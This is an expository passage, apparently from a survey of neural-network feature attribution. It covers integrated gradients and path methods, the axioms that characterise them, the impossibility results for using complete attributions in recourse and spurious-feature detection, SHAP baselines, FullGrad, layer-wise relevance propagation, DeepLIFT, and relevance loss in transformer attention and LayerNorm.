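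Sundararajan and colleagues also require *sensitivity*, which means that if the input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get some credit. Integrated gradients satisfies this because it is complete and gives no credit to unchanged features, for which xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0. The changed feature must therefore get the whole difference in output. Completeness alone is not enough, since a method that gave the whole difference to an unchanged feature would be complete but fail sensitivity.

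### Many complete answers for one function

The chain rule holds along curved paths as well as straight ones, so any path from the baseline to the input defines a complete method, which Sundararajan and colleagues call a *path method*. Suppose F = x₁x₂², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), so the output rises by 1.

Along the straight line, both inputs equal α. The gradient for x₁ is x₂² = α², which averages ⅓, and the gradient for x₂ is 2x₁x₂ = 2α², which averages ⅔. If x₁ changes first instead, the output stays the same until x₂ changes, so x₂ gets all the credit.

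| Route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (integrated gradients) | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders (Shapley) | ½ | ½ |

Curved paths give the remaining splits. Along the curve x₂ = x₁ᵏ, the first input gets 1/(2k + 1), so a suitable k > 0 produces any split in which both credits are positive. All of these splits satisfy completeness, so completeness alone is not enough to choose between them.

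When the baseline is zero, integrated gradients divides the value of a product of powers among the inputs in proportion to their exponents. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider a product in which one input has exponent 100 and the other has exponent 1. Integrated gradients gives the first input 100/101 of the total, while the Shapley value gives each input half. They call the equal split naive given the function's structure.

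The straight line looks less attractive for some other functions. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the line. The Shapley value gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective. Setting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0, so its zero credit under integrated gradients does not mean that x₂ was unnecessary.

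### Axioms that select the straight line

The 2017 argument for the straight line had two steps. The first borrowed a theorem from the economics of cost sharing. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, it showed that only path methods satisfy completeness together with these axioms:

- **Implementation invariance:** networks that compute the same function get the same credits.
- **Linearity:** the credits for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their credits.
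- **Dummy:** the null-player axiom, with inputs as the players.

The second step was the claim that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Preserving symmetry means giving two inputs equal credit whenever swapping them never changes the function and they have equal baselines and equal actual values. For the product x₁x₂, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each input ½. The curve x₂ = x₁² between the same points gives them ⅓ and ⅔, so it doesn't preserve symmetry.

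Both steps needed correction. Averages of several paths also satisfy the axioms, as the 2017 paper acknowledges for the Shapley value. Later work found further counterexamples, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn trace to differences between cost sharing and machine learning. They add an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*, which requires that no input receive negative credit if moving the inputs from the baseline towards their actual values never lowers the output. The only methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are path methods in which no input ever moves backwards, and averages of them.

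The symmetry step failed because the axiom applies only to inputs that start equal and end equal. As Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021, a method can satisfy it by following the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fix this by adding *affine scale invariance*, which requires credits to stay the same when an input changes units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. If every input differs from its baseline, a change of units can turn the baseline into (0, …, 0) and the input into (1, …, 1). All the inputs then start and end equal, so symmetry requires the straight line, and the line stays straight when the units are changed back.

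Other sets of axioms lead to integrated gradients without assuming a single path. One set adds *proportionality*, which requires each credit to be proportional to its input when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), the output is 64 and the proportional credits are 16 and 48, while the Shapley value gives 19 and 45. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this axiom looks more sensible for investors who pool their money than for the inputs of a model.

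A different set of axioms is based on rates of change. If one function rises at least as fast in one of its inputs as a second function does in some other input, everywhere between the baseline and the actual input, then the first function's input must get at least as much credit per unit of change. Another set implies completeness without listing it as an axiom. It requires the credit for a product of powers to be divided according to the exponents, and the credits for a smooth function to be the limit of the credits for its polynomial approximations.

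Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any one method is best, and they use the less common axioms to judge where integrated gradients is suitable. For x₁x₂², an analyst should therefore prefer a credit split of ⅓ and ⅔ to one of ½ and ½ only if the exponents ought to affect the credit.

### What the sum can and cannot check

The sum of the credits shows whether a calculation used enough steps. With 10 steps, the 2017 formula gives the two inputs of x₁x₂² credits of 0.385 and 0.77, which sum to 1.155 instead of 1. With 100 steps, the sum is 1.015. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this gap is exactly the error in the numerical integral of the output's change along the path. The number of steps needed depends on the model. Sundararajan and colleagues got within 5% of the correct sum with their usual number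 of steps, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear.

The newer method in *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) also has to estimate the direction of its path numerically, which introduces a second error. The paper reports the gap for each sample.

The gap measures only the error in the total, so errors in the separate credits can cancel. For x₁² − x₂² with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the correct credits are 1 and −1. A single-step calculation gives 2 and −2. Both pairs sum to 0, the true change in the output, so the check passes even though each credit is twice its correct value.

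Completeness holds for every baseline, so satisfying it doesn't show that the baseline is a good one. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, show a photograph of black jets that a network classified correctly. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients treated the jets as unimportant. They attribute this to the straight path, but the baseline contributes at least as much to the problem. A pixel that is already black has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so it gets no credit on a straight path, however the model uses it.

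Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, but warn that this isn't sufficient. Someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and credits measured from that picture would partly reflect the alteration. The baseline should therefore also contain no signal, like a black image or pure noise. For text, they use a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no actual word, so the path starts from an input the network never receives in practice.

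Credit can depend more on how the output varies near the path than on its values along the path. For example, adding 0.01 · sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) to a model changes the output by at most 0.01 anywhere, and not at all on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). But it adds 10 to the credit of x₁ and subtracts 10 from the credit of x₂. The sum is unchanged, so the completeness check cannot detect the shift.

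### New paths with the same total

Researchers have tried to reduce such noise by changing the path. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the straight-line path introduces an image's fine detail at the same rate as its broad shapes, and that this detail can cause erratic gradients. Their method uses a standard matrix decomposition to break the difference between the image and the baseline into components, then introduces the largest ones first. The credits still sum to the same total because only the path changes.

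Kim and colleagues tested the credit assignments by adding pixels in order of credit, then removing them in the same order, and comparing the network's confidence in each case. A larger difference is better. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the difference for one network was 0.16 with the straight path and 0.34 with the new one, which took about 16% more computing time. On a set of flower photographs, two other path methods beat the new path with the same network. In a pilot study on text, it came close to ordinary integrated gradients only with settings that made its path nearly straight. Kim and colleagues also state that neither their rule for choosing the path nor the usual axioms guarantee a faithful explanation.

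Salek and Enguehard choose a path that avoids regions where the output changes steeply. They tested it on 100 photographs by hiding the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the predicted probability fell. The average fall across different amounts of hiding was 0.27, compared with 0.21 for the straight line. Their method took about 14 minutes per image instead of one second, and they report no confidence intervals.

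Completeness allows large positive and negative credits to cancel, so they also propose a stricter rule that the absolute values of the credits must sum to the absolute change in output. They present a theorem that a path method satisfies this rule exactly when it takes the path of least resistance, but this cannot be true in general. The gradient of 2x₁ − x₂ is the same everywhere, so every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives x₁ a credit of 2 and x₂ a credit of −1, which is correct because x₂ lowers the output. The absolute values of these credits sum to 3, but the output changes by only 1.

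Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight line and change how each step is shared out. At every step, they divide the change in output among the pixels using weights that sum to 1:

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i and τ is a setting that makes the weights more even as it grows. Each step is fully distributed, so the total is right.

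These credits were, on average, about 47 times as stable under small changes to the image as those of the next-best method, and agreement with the outlines of the pictured objects improved by about 24%. The gain almost disappeared in tests of whether the credits ranked the pixels in a useful order. The method led by an average of 0.44% on ImageNet and trailed by 0.40% on a set of pet photographs. Myana and colleagues warn that stability does not guarantee faithfulness. An enormous τ would make the credits complete and very stable, but they would be useless because every pixel would get the same share.

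The weights can also assign credit wrongly even when the total is correct. They are always positive, even for an input with zero gradient, so an input that the model ignores can get credit. For 2x₁ − x₂ with the usual setting of τ = 3, the credits from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are about 0.73 and 0.27. They sum correctly to 1, but x₂ gets positive credit although it lowers the output.

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) replaces the moving point with a moving distribution. The method tracks the model's expected output as information about the features is gradually revealed, and divides all of the change in that expected output among the features.

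*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that weighting some stretches of the path more than others generally breaks completeness. If the weight at each point of the line is 2α, the credits for x₁x₂² become ½ and 1, which sum to 1.5 instead of 1. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives up completeness by summing credits over many paths, though averaging over paths with the same endpoints would have preserved it.

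### How close complete methods are to gradient times input

Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They assume completeness relative to one fixed baseline, linearity, and the dummy axiom, which they call sensitivity but which differs from the sensitivity axiom described earlier.

Their proof starts with a function of a single input. The dummy axiom gives every other input zero, so completeness gives the whole change to that one. By linearity, the credits for any sum of one-input functions are then fixed as well. A linear function is such a sum, and any smooth function is a linear function plus a remainder R that reflects its curvature. Taking the linear approximation at a point x₀ gives

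φᵢ(x, F) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x₀) + φᵢ(x, R).

If x₀ is the input itself and the baseline is zero, the first term is the gradient times the input, one of the simplest attribution methods. When all inputs are between 0 and 1, Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the overall size of the remainder's credits by ½LdM. Here d is the number of inputs, M is the function's maximum curvature, and L limits how much the credits can change when the model's output changes slightly.

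For a linear model, the remainder M is zero, so every method that satisfies the axioms gives the same answer. For x₁x₂² at (1, 1), the gradient times the input is 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, a total of 3. The remainder contributes −⅔ and −4⁄3 under integrated gradients, and −½ and −3⁄2 under the Shapley value. The two methods differ only in the remainder, which is large here.

The bound applies in fewer cases than the formula. In the sine example, a change of 0.01 in the output moved the credits by 10, and a faster oscillation would move them further, so integrated gradients has no finite L. A more direct argument does give a similar bound for integrated gradients, because a gradient can change by at most M times the distance travelled. Networks built from ReLUs have kinks, where curvature is undefined. Taimeskhanov and Garreau handle these by smoothing the network slightly, but less smoothing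 leaves sharper bends and a larger M.

Measurements on real networks are mixed. In Salek and Enguehard's hiding test, gradient times input and integrated gradients both scored 0.21. In Kim and colleagues' ImageNet test, gradient times input scored 0.10 and integrated gradients scored 0.16, so the remainder can matter in practice.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau object to the resemblance because gradient times input has known faults, such as tending to highlight edges whatever the model has learned. They also find that small changes to the axioms produce contradictions. Without a baseline, the credits for a constant function would have to sum to the constant, but the dummy axiom makes them all zero. The dummy axiom also can't be made local, so that an input gets zero credit if it has no effect near the point in question. Where a function has levelled off, this local rule would make every credit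 zero, but completeness requires the credits to sum to the full change from the baseline.

They therefore keep only linearity, which they consider reasonable for any method. They choose credits for the simplest functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and build other functions by adding these together. In one version, an input's credit is the model's average output when that input has its actual value and the others vary evenly between 0 and 1. For x₁x₂² at (1, 1), the credits are ⅓ and ½, which sum to 5⁄6. A third input that the model never used would get ⅙, the model's overall average. These credits are average outputs, so an analyst can't read them as shares of a change in the output.

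## What complete attributions fail to say about nearby inputs

A model with a single feature x might compute f(x) = x(3 − x). With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 2. Every complete method credits x with +2, because x is the only feature. But the slope at 2 is −1, and raising x from 2 to 2.1 lowers the output from 2 to 1.89.

The credit of +2 correctly describes the move from 0 to 2. The model g(x) = x would give the same credit, since it also returns 0 at 0 and 2 at 2, but g keeps rising. Someone who knows only the prediction and the credit cannot tell the two models apart, and so cannot tell which way to move x.

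Two common uses of attributions depend on knowing how a model behaves near an input. In *recourse*, a person who has received a bad decision, such as a refused loan, wants to know what to change to get a better one. In a search for *spurious features*, a developer wants to know whether the model responds to something it should ignore, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at either task in the worst case.

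### Attributions as evidence in a test

The theorem treats the user as running a hypothesis test between two claims about the model near the input x. For recourse, H₀ might be that a small increase in a feature raises the output, and H₁ that it lowers the output. The user sees the attributions and chooses a hypothesis, and this choice may be partly random.

*Specificity* is the probability of correctly choosing H₀, taken for the least favourable model that satisfies H₀. *Sensitivity* is the probability of correctly choosing H₁, again for the least favourable model. A user who ignores the attributions and picks H₁ with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. According to the theorem, no test based on complete and linear attributions can beat this:

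specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The two conditions on the method are:

- **Complete:** as before, measured from the average output over the baseline distribution, for every model and every baseline.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the credit that its own function would get alone.

This second condition is stronger than the linearity axiom for integrated gradients, which only requires that the credits for a sum of models be the sum of their credits. A rule for two features could credit the first with its slope and the second with the rest of the total. That rule is complete and satisfies linearity, but it reveals the first feature's slope exactly. It fails the stronger condition because the second feature's credit depends on the first feature's function. Conditional SHAP also fails the stronger condition, since it can credit a feature that the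 model never uses, so the theorem doesn't cover conditional SHAP.

There are two further assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour under test near x with almost any behaviour further away. Neural networks easily satisfy this. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the hypotheses describe. The opening example meets this condition because the hypotheses concern values near 2 and the baseline is 0.

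### Changing the model far from the input

The proof takes one model from each hypothesis, both of them sums of one-feature functions. For such a model, the two conditions fix the credit of feature j:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − the average of fⱼ over the baseline.

The average depends on values of fⱼ far from the input, so we can give the credit any value by changing fⱼ only away from xⱼ. Suppose we bend the curve x(3 − x) so that it starts at 5 instead of 0 but is unchanged around 2. The credit at 2 falls from 2 to −3, while the slope there is still −1.

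Repeating this for every feature gives two models with identical credits, one satisfying H₀ and the other H₁. The test uses the same information in both cases, so it returns H₁ with the same probability p. Its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p. Also showing the user the prediction wouldn't help, because adding a constant to one model can make the two predictions match without changing its slopes or credits.

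The credit can also change with the population, even when the model stays the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example x₁ − x₂² with x₂ = 4, where the slope for x₂ is −8. The Shapley value of x₂ is −3 if x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, and +12 if it is spread evenly between 2 and 8. A person who used the sign to decide how to raise the output would lower x₂ in the first population and raise it in the second, but raising x₂ lowers the output in both.

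### How often the sign is wrong

A worst-case theorem can't be used to predict how often credit and slope will have opposite signs, because that depends on which models the user is likely to meet. Suppose the model is ax + bx², with a and b drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the input is positive with a baseline of 0. The credit then has the sign of a + bx, and the slope has the sign of a + 2bx. These signs disagree at most 11% of the time, whatever the input. With x¹⁰ in place of x², they can disagree up to about 30% of the time. A user would need to know something about the typical shape of the model to judge how far to trust the sign of a credit.

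Bilodeau and colleagues ran the recourse and spurious-feature tasks on networks trained on tabular and image data. They compared SHAP and integrated gradients with three simpler methods that need not be complete: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input; and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered versions of the input.

The simpler methods sometimes did better than SHAP and integrated gradients on the tabular data, while every method was close to chance on the images. The tabular results are consistent with the theorem, but completeness can't explain the failure on images, because the incomplete methods did no better there.

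Spurious features had already caused difficulty in an earlier test. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artificial signals in training data, confirmed that the resulting models relied on them, and tested whether explanations would reveal that reliance to a user who didn't know what to look for. The explanations included attributions, scores for human concepts and rankings of training examples, so the concern was not specific to methods with a fixed total.

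Part of the difficulty is that "spurious" has several meanings. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with the target but still help a model predict it. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and another records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. SHAP, integrated gradients, LIME and the plain gradient all give the second sensor non-zero importance, even though its reading is unrelated to the signal. That seems correct as a description of the model, which does use the sensor, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which measurements are related to the target.

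An attribution of zero is equally ambiguous. *Null importance* (2026) points out that what a zero Shapley value means depends entirely on how the game assigns values to coalitions.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model. For example, two evaluations are enough to show that increasing x from 2 to 2.1 lowers the output of x(3 − x) from 2 to 1.89.

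When several features may change together, the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of features. Testing two values for each of 10 features takes 1,024 evaluations, and testing three takes 59,049. Exact SHAP has the same problem because it needs the value of every coalition. Neither calculation is feasible for thousands of pixels, but a user can still test a few specific changes.

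Direct querying doesn't divide the output among the features, so it can't replace an attribution when someone needs shares of a total. It also answers only the questions the user thinks to ask. A developer who doesn't know which features might be spurious still has to decide which ones to test, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that attributions will identify the right ones.

### What causes the failure

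Completeness alone causes the failure only when there is a single feature, because it then determines that feature's credit. With several features, a rule can satisfy completeness by giving the first feature credit equal to its slope and the second whatever remains of the total.

Dropping completeness doesn't by itself solve the problem either. The proof uses only models without interactions, and all semivalues give the same credits for such models. The Banzhaf index and leave-one-out therefore fail in the same way as the Shapley value if they use the same baseline, even though their credits don't have to sum to a fixed total.

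The distance to the baseline matters more. With a baseline of 1.9 instead of 0, the complete credit for x(3 − x) at 2 is 2 − 2.09 = −0.09, which has the same sign as the slope at 2. Sarpong and Commey describe interventional SHAP as measuring how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value. When features interact, SHAP averages this change over different settings of the other features. Both cases involve a comparison with the baseline, so a user who asks about a small step from the present input needs a different comparison.

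*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* supports this view. It shows that eight popular methods, including SHAP's usual approximation, integrated gradients, LIME and the plain gradient, all approximate the model with a simpler function. They differ only in the neighbourhood over which they approximate it and in how they measure the error.

#### Moving the baseline closer

*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian et al., 2021) keeps all the Shapley axioms but gives more weight to baseline inputs near the one being explained. In one example, a model outputs 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise, so with x₂ = 2 the output jumps from −4 to 8 as x₁ crosses zero. Ordinary SHAP gives x₁ the same credit however far it is from the jump, while the local version gives it less credit the farther away it is. In another example, the input is at a local minimum, but its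 output is above the population average. Ordinary SHAP gives it positive credit, and the local version gives it negative credit.

Even with nearby baselines, complete credit doesn't necessarily reflect the slope. If the baseline values are spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5, the average of x(3 − x) is about 1.92, so the credit at x = 2 is +0.08 even though the slope is −1. The lower values on one side offset the higher values on the other, leaving only the effect of the curvature. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) similarly finds that baselines centred on the input give non-zero Shapley values only for strongly even or nonlinear functions. The credits also shrink to zero as the neighbourhood shrinks, because their total is the difference between the output and its local average.

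A baseline can instead be a change that the user is considering. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses *counterfactuals*, similar inputs that would get a different decision. In one example, the model approves a case if it has feature 1 and either feature 2 or both features 3 and 4. The actual case has all six features, and the counterfactual removes the first five.

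| Feature | Shapley share | Equal share for every changed feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (necessary) | 7/12 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 3/12 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 1/12 | 1/5 |
| 5 (changed, but irrelevant) | 0 | 1/5 |
| 6 (unchanged) | 0 | 0 |

Both columns sum to 1, the size of the change in the decision, but only the Shapley shares show that feature 5 is irrelevant and that feature 1 matters most. Even the Shapley shares don't show which changes would be enough to reverse the decision. Removing feature 2 alone would leave the approval in place, because features 3 and 4 would still support it.

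*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) applies the same idea to changes in numerical features. It divides the move from the input to the counterfactual into small steps and treats each step as a player, so the shares depend on the shape of the function between the two points. In one example, this reallocated 7.4% of the total change compared with an equal split of the interactions.

Complete scores may also be more useful for questions about large changes. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP scores for features inside a language model by switching those features off. Over 100 sentences, scores computed for each sentence indicated the direction of the effect better than scores averaged across sentences. They also seemed better at ranking the features by importance, but only when the comparison included features inactive in the sentence.

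#### The worst-case standard

The theorem sets a demanding standard because a test must succeed for every model in a very rich class. The plain gradient would often fail it too. For example, x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) has a slope of −9 at some points, but increasing x by 0.1 from any of them raises the output. The gradient at those points gives the correct direction of change for an infinitesimal step, but not for the larger step a person might take.

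Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove a broader result of this type. They start with all the models that agree with a given prediction, then keep only those that also agree with the explanation. An explanation is *informative* if the remaining models are less able, as a class, to fit random labels than the original set. Gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, because changing a function near one point can give it the required gradient there and barely affect it elsewhere. Gradients become informative when the function's slopes and the rate at which they change have known limits.

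SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because a deep enough tree can fit any set of data points using regions too small to affect the SHAP scores at the input. This holds even when the model is a sum of one-feature trees, for which SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. For trees of limited depth, SHAP is informative given enough data points.

Completeness is useful in that last result because the scores sum to the prediction minus the average output, so anyone who knows the prediction and the scores can calculate the average. A shallow tree has few regions, so knowing its average rules out some ways of fitting the data. Günther and colleagues recommend that developers publish guarantees about the simplicity of the model or the stability of its explanations, because a single explanation of an unrestricted model reveals little.

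Such a guarantee can make the sign of a complete credit reliable. For a function of one feature whose second derivative never exceeds M in size,

| credit − slope × distance from the baseline | ≤ ½M × distance².

A credit of 2 at a distance of 2 therefore guarantees a positive slope if M is less than 1. For x(3 − x), M is 2, so the guarantee doesn't apply. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* uses the same kind of bound for models with many features, but a deep network may have no useful limit on its curvature.

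*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) has a similar name but concerns a different problem. It proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete. Here "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that credit sums to a total. The paper also describes Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

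### Local weights and the missing bias terms

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, identify a more direct conflict between completeness and local behaviour. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and within each one the output is w · x + b for some fixed weights w and bias b. A *saliency map* scores every input feature. Srinivas and Fleuret call a map *weakly dependent* on the input if it depends only on w and b, and so stays constant within each region. The plain gradient has this property because it equals w.

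An attribution map whose scores sum to the change in output generally cannot be weakly dependent. A weakly dependent map stays the same when the input moves within a linear region, but the output usually changes, so the sum of the scores would have to change too. Integrated gradients satisfies the sum rule and is not weakly dependent. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a baseline of (0, 0) and a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise.

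| Input | Local slopes | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3 and 1 | 10 and 6 |

The output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three inputs, but x₂ gets more credit at the first and equal credit at the second. This is because the straight line from the baseline starts in the region where x₂ has the larger slope, and the closer the input is to that region, the more of the path lies inside it.

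Their theorem uses a broader definition of completeness, which requires only that one can recover the output from the map and the input. The map can therefore show just the weights and let the reader multiply them by x. The conflict remains because a model with D inputs has D weights and one bias in each region, or D + 1 numbers, while the map has only D. Two different local models must then share a map, and no single formula can recover both of their outputs throughout the region. This argument requires the map to vary continuously with the weights and bias, since a contrived code could otherwise pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits.

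The conflict disappears for ReLU networks without biases, because their output equals the gradient times the input. When attributions use a baseline, it also disappears if the input and the baseline lie in the same linear region.

For other networks, Srinivas and Fleuret add the biases to the list of parts that receive credit. The output of a ReLU network is exactly

f(x) = Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ,

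where the second sum covers every bias in the network. The bias terms act as a *remainder term*, an explicit entry for what the listed inputs do not account for. In the earlier example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output at x = 2 is 1 and the slope is 0. The formula gives 0 to the input, 1 to the outer bias and 0 to the inner one. At x = ½, it gives ½ to the input, 1 to the outer bias and −1 to the inner one, which sum to the output of ½. The analyst can see both the local slope and the full total, without having to choose a baseline.

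A large network has too many biases for a person to read one by one, so for image networks Srinivas and Fleuret combine the terms into a single picture called FullGrad. When they blacked out the pixels that each method ranked lowest, FullGrad's choices changed the network's output least. In a separate test, they removed the highest-ranked pixels and retrained the network, and FullGrad's choices reduced its accuracy most. But because FullGrad is a single map, it cannot be both complete and weakly dependent. It also discards the signs of the credits, and it did poorly in a test of turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by removing the right pixels. Keeping the signs improved that result but worsened those on the two main tests.

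## Layer-wise relevance propagation and conservation

Integrated gradients fixes only the final total. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which Bach and others introduced in 2015 for image classifiers, aims for conservation, the stricter rule that keeps the total the same at every layer. It starts with the output, such as the score for "cat", and passes it back towards the input one layer at a time. Each neuron receives a share, its *relevance*, and divides it among the neurons that feed into it.

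The relevance scores sum to the output itself rather than to its change from a baseline, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one. The analyst can also stop at any layer and still have shares of the whole output. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early application to language models, stopped at the attention heads because it measured the relevance of heads rather than words.

### Dividing one neuron's relevance

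An input's contribution to a neuron is its activation multiplied by the weight that connects them. Write zᵢⱼ for the contribution of input i to neuron j, and R for relevance. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

Contributions of 3 and 1 therefore get ¾ and ¼ of the neuron's relevance. The rule works less well when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has relevance 1 and its inputs contribute 2 and −1.9, which sum to 0.1. The shares are 2/0.1 = 20 and −1.9/0.1 = −19. They add up to 1, but they are a poor guide to the inputs' effects. If the neuron is a ReLU and the rest of the network multiplies its output by 10, removing the first input lowers the result from 1 to 0, a fall of only 1 for an input with a share of 20.

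Several variants of the rule keep the shares smaller:

| Rule | Share of the input contributing 2 | Share of the input contributing −1.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20 | −19 | 1 |
| Epsilon (ε = 0.1) | 10 | −9.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | 1.90 | −0.90 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 1, β = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The *epsilon rule* moves the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε, here from 0.1 to 0.2. This stabilizer absorbs half of the relevance, but the two shares keep the same ratio as before. The rule therefore reduces the influence of neurons whose inputs nearly cancel, while a neuron with contributions of 2 and 1 would still pass on 97% of its relevance.

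The *gamma rule* multiplies the positive contributions by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance, which conserves the total. The *alpha-beta rule* divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. This conserves the total if the neuron has contributions of both signs. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with only positive contributions would pass on twice the relevance it received.

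All five rows of the table describe the same neuron, so an LRP score is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it. Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of attribution methods to unstated choices like this.

### Biases and DeepLIFT

Most neurons also have a *bias*, a constant that they add to their inputs' contributions. The denominator normally includes it, so the bias takes a share of the relevance that never reaches the network's input. With a bias of 0.4 in the example, the neuron's sum is 0.5. The inputs get 4 and −3.8, a total of 0.2, and the bias takes the other 0.8. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that the inputs' relevances add up to exactly the output only when every bias is zero. Setting the biases to zero and comparing the two values is therefore a way to check LRP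 software.

For networks built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. The missing relevance then equals the bias terms that Srinivas and Fleuret added to complete the sum.

*DeepLIFT*, which Shrikumar and others proposed in 2017, avoids the leak by measuring each neuron's change from its value on a reference input. A bias is the same for both inputs, so it cancels, and the credits sum to the difference between the two outputs. In the earlier example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the outer bias received all the credit. With a reference of x = 0, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio of the changes is ½. Multiplying the change in x, which is 2, by this ratio gives x a credit of 1, the same as integrated gradients gives.

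### How transformers lose relevance

Modern language models are *transformers*. Their *attention* layers replace each token's vector with an average of other tokens' vectors, weighted by how well the tokens match. *LayerNorm* then keeps the numbers in a steady range by subtracting their mean and dividing by roughly their standard deviation. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) show in *XAI for Transformers* that gradient times input fails to conserve relevance in both attention and LayerNorm.

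The problem in attention resembles the earlier double counting in products, because a token affects the result both through its content and through the weights. If the contents and the matching scores both average zero, the relevance going into the layer exceeds the relevance coming out by

2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ,

where q stands for the matching scores, x for the token vectors and yⱼ for the layer's outputs. The excess is zero if the scores are unrelated to the contents, but the model computes the scores from the contents.

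LayerNorm has the opposite effect. Doubling all its inputs leaves its output almost unchanged, because the divisor doubles too, and gradient times input measures the response to exactly this kind of scaling. Ali and colleagues prove that

relevance at the input = (1 − Var/(ε + Var)) × relevance at the output,

where Var is the variance of the inputs and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.01, about 1% of the relevance gets through.

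Their remedy is to treat the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor as constants when computing the explanation. Both steps then become linear, and gradient times input conserves relevance apart from the biases. With this change, the scores for a film-review model and a digit classifier summed to roughly each model's output. Without it, the totals for the digit classifier were almost anticorrelated with its output.

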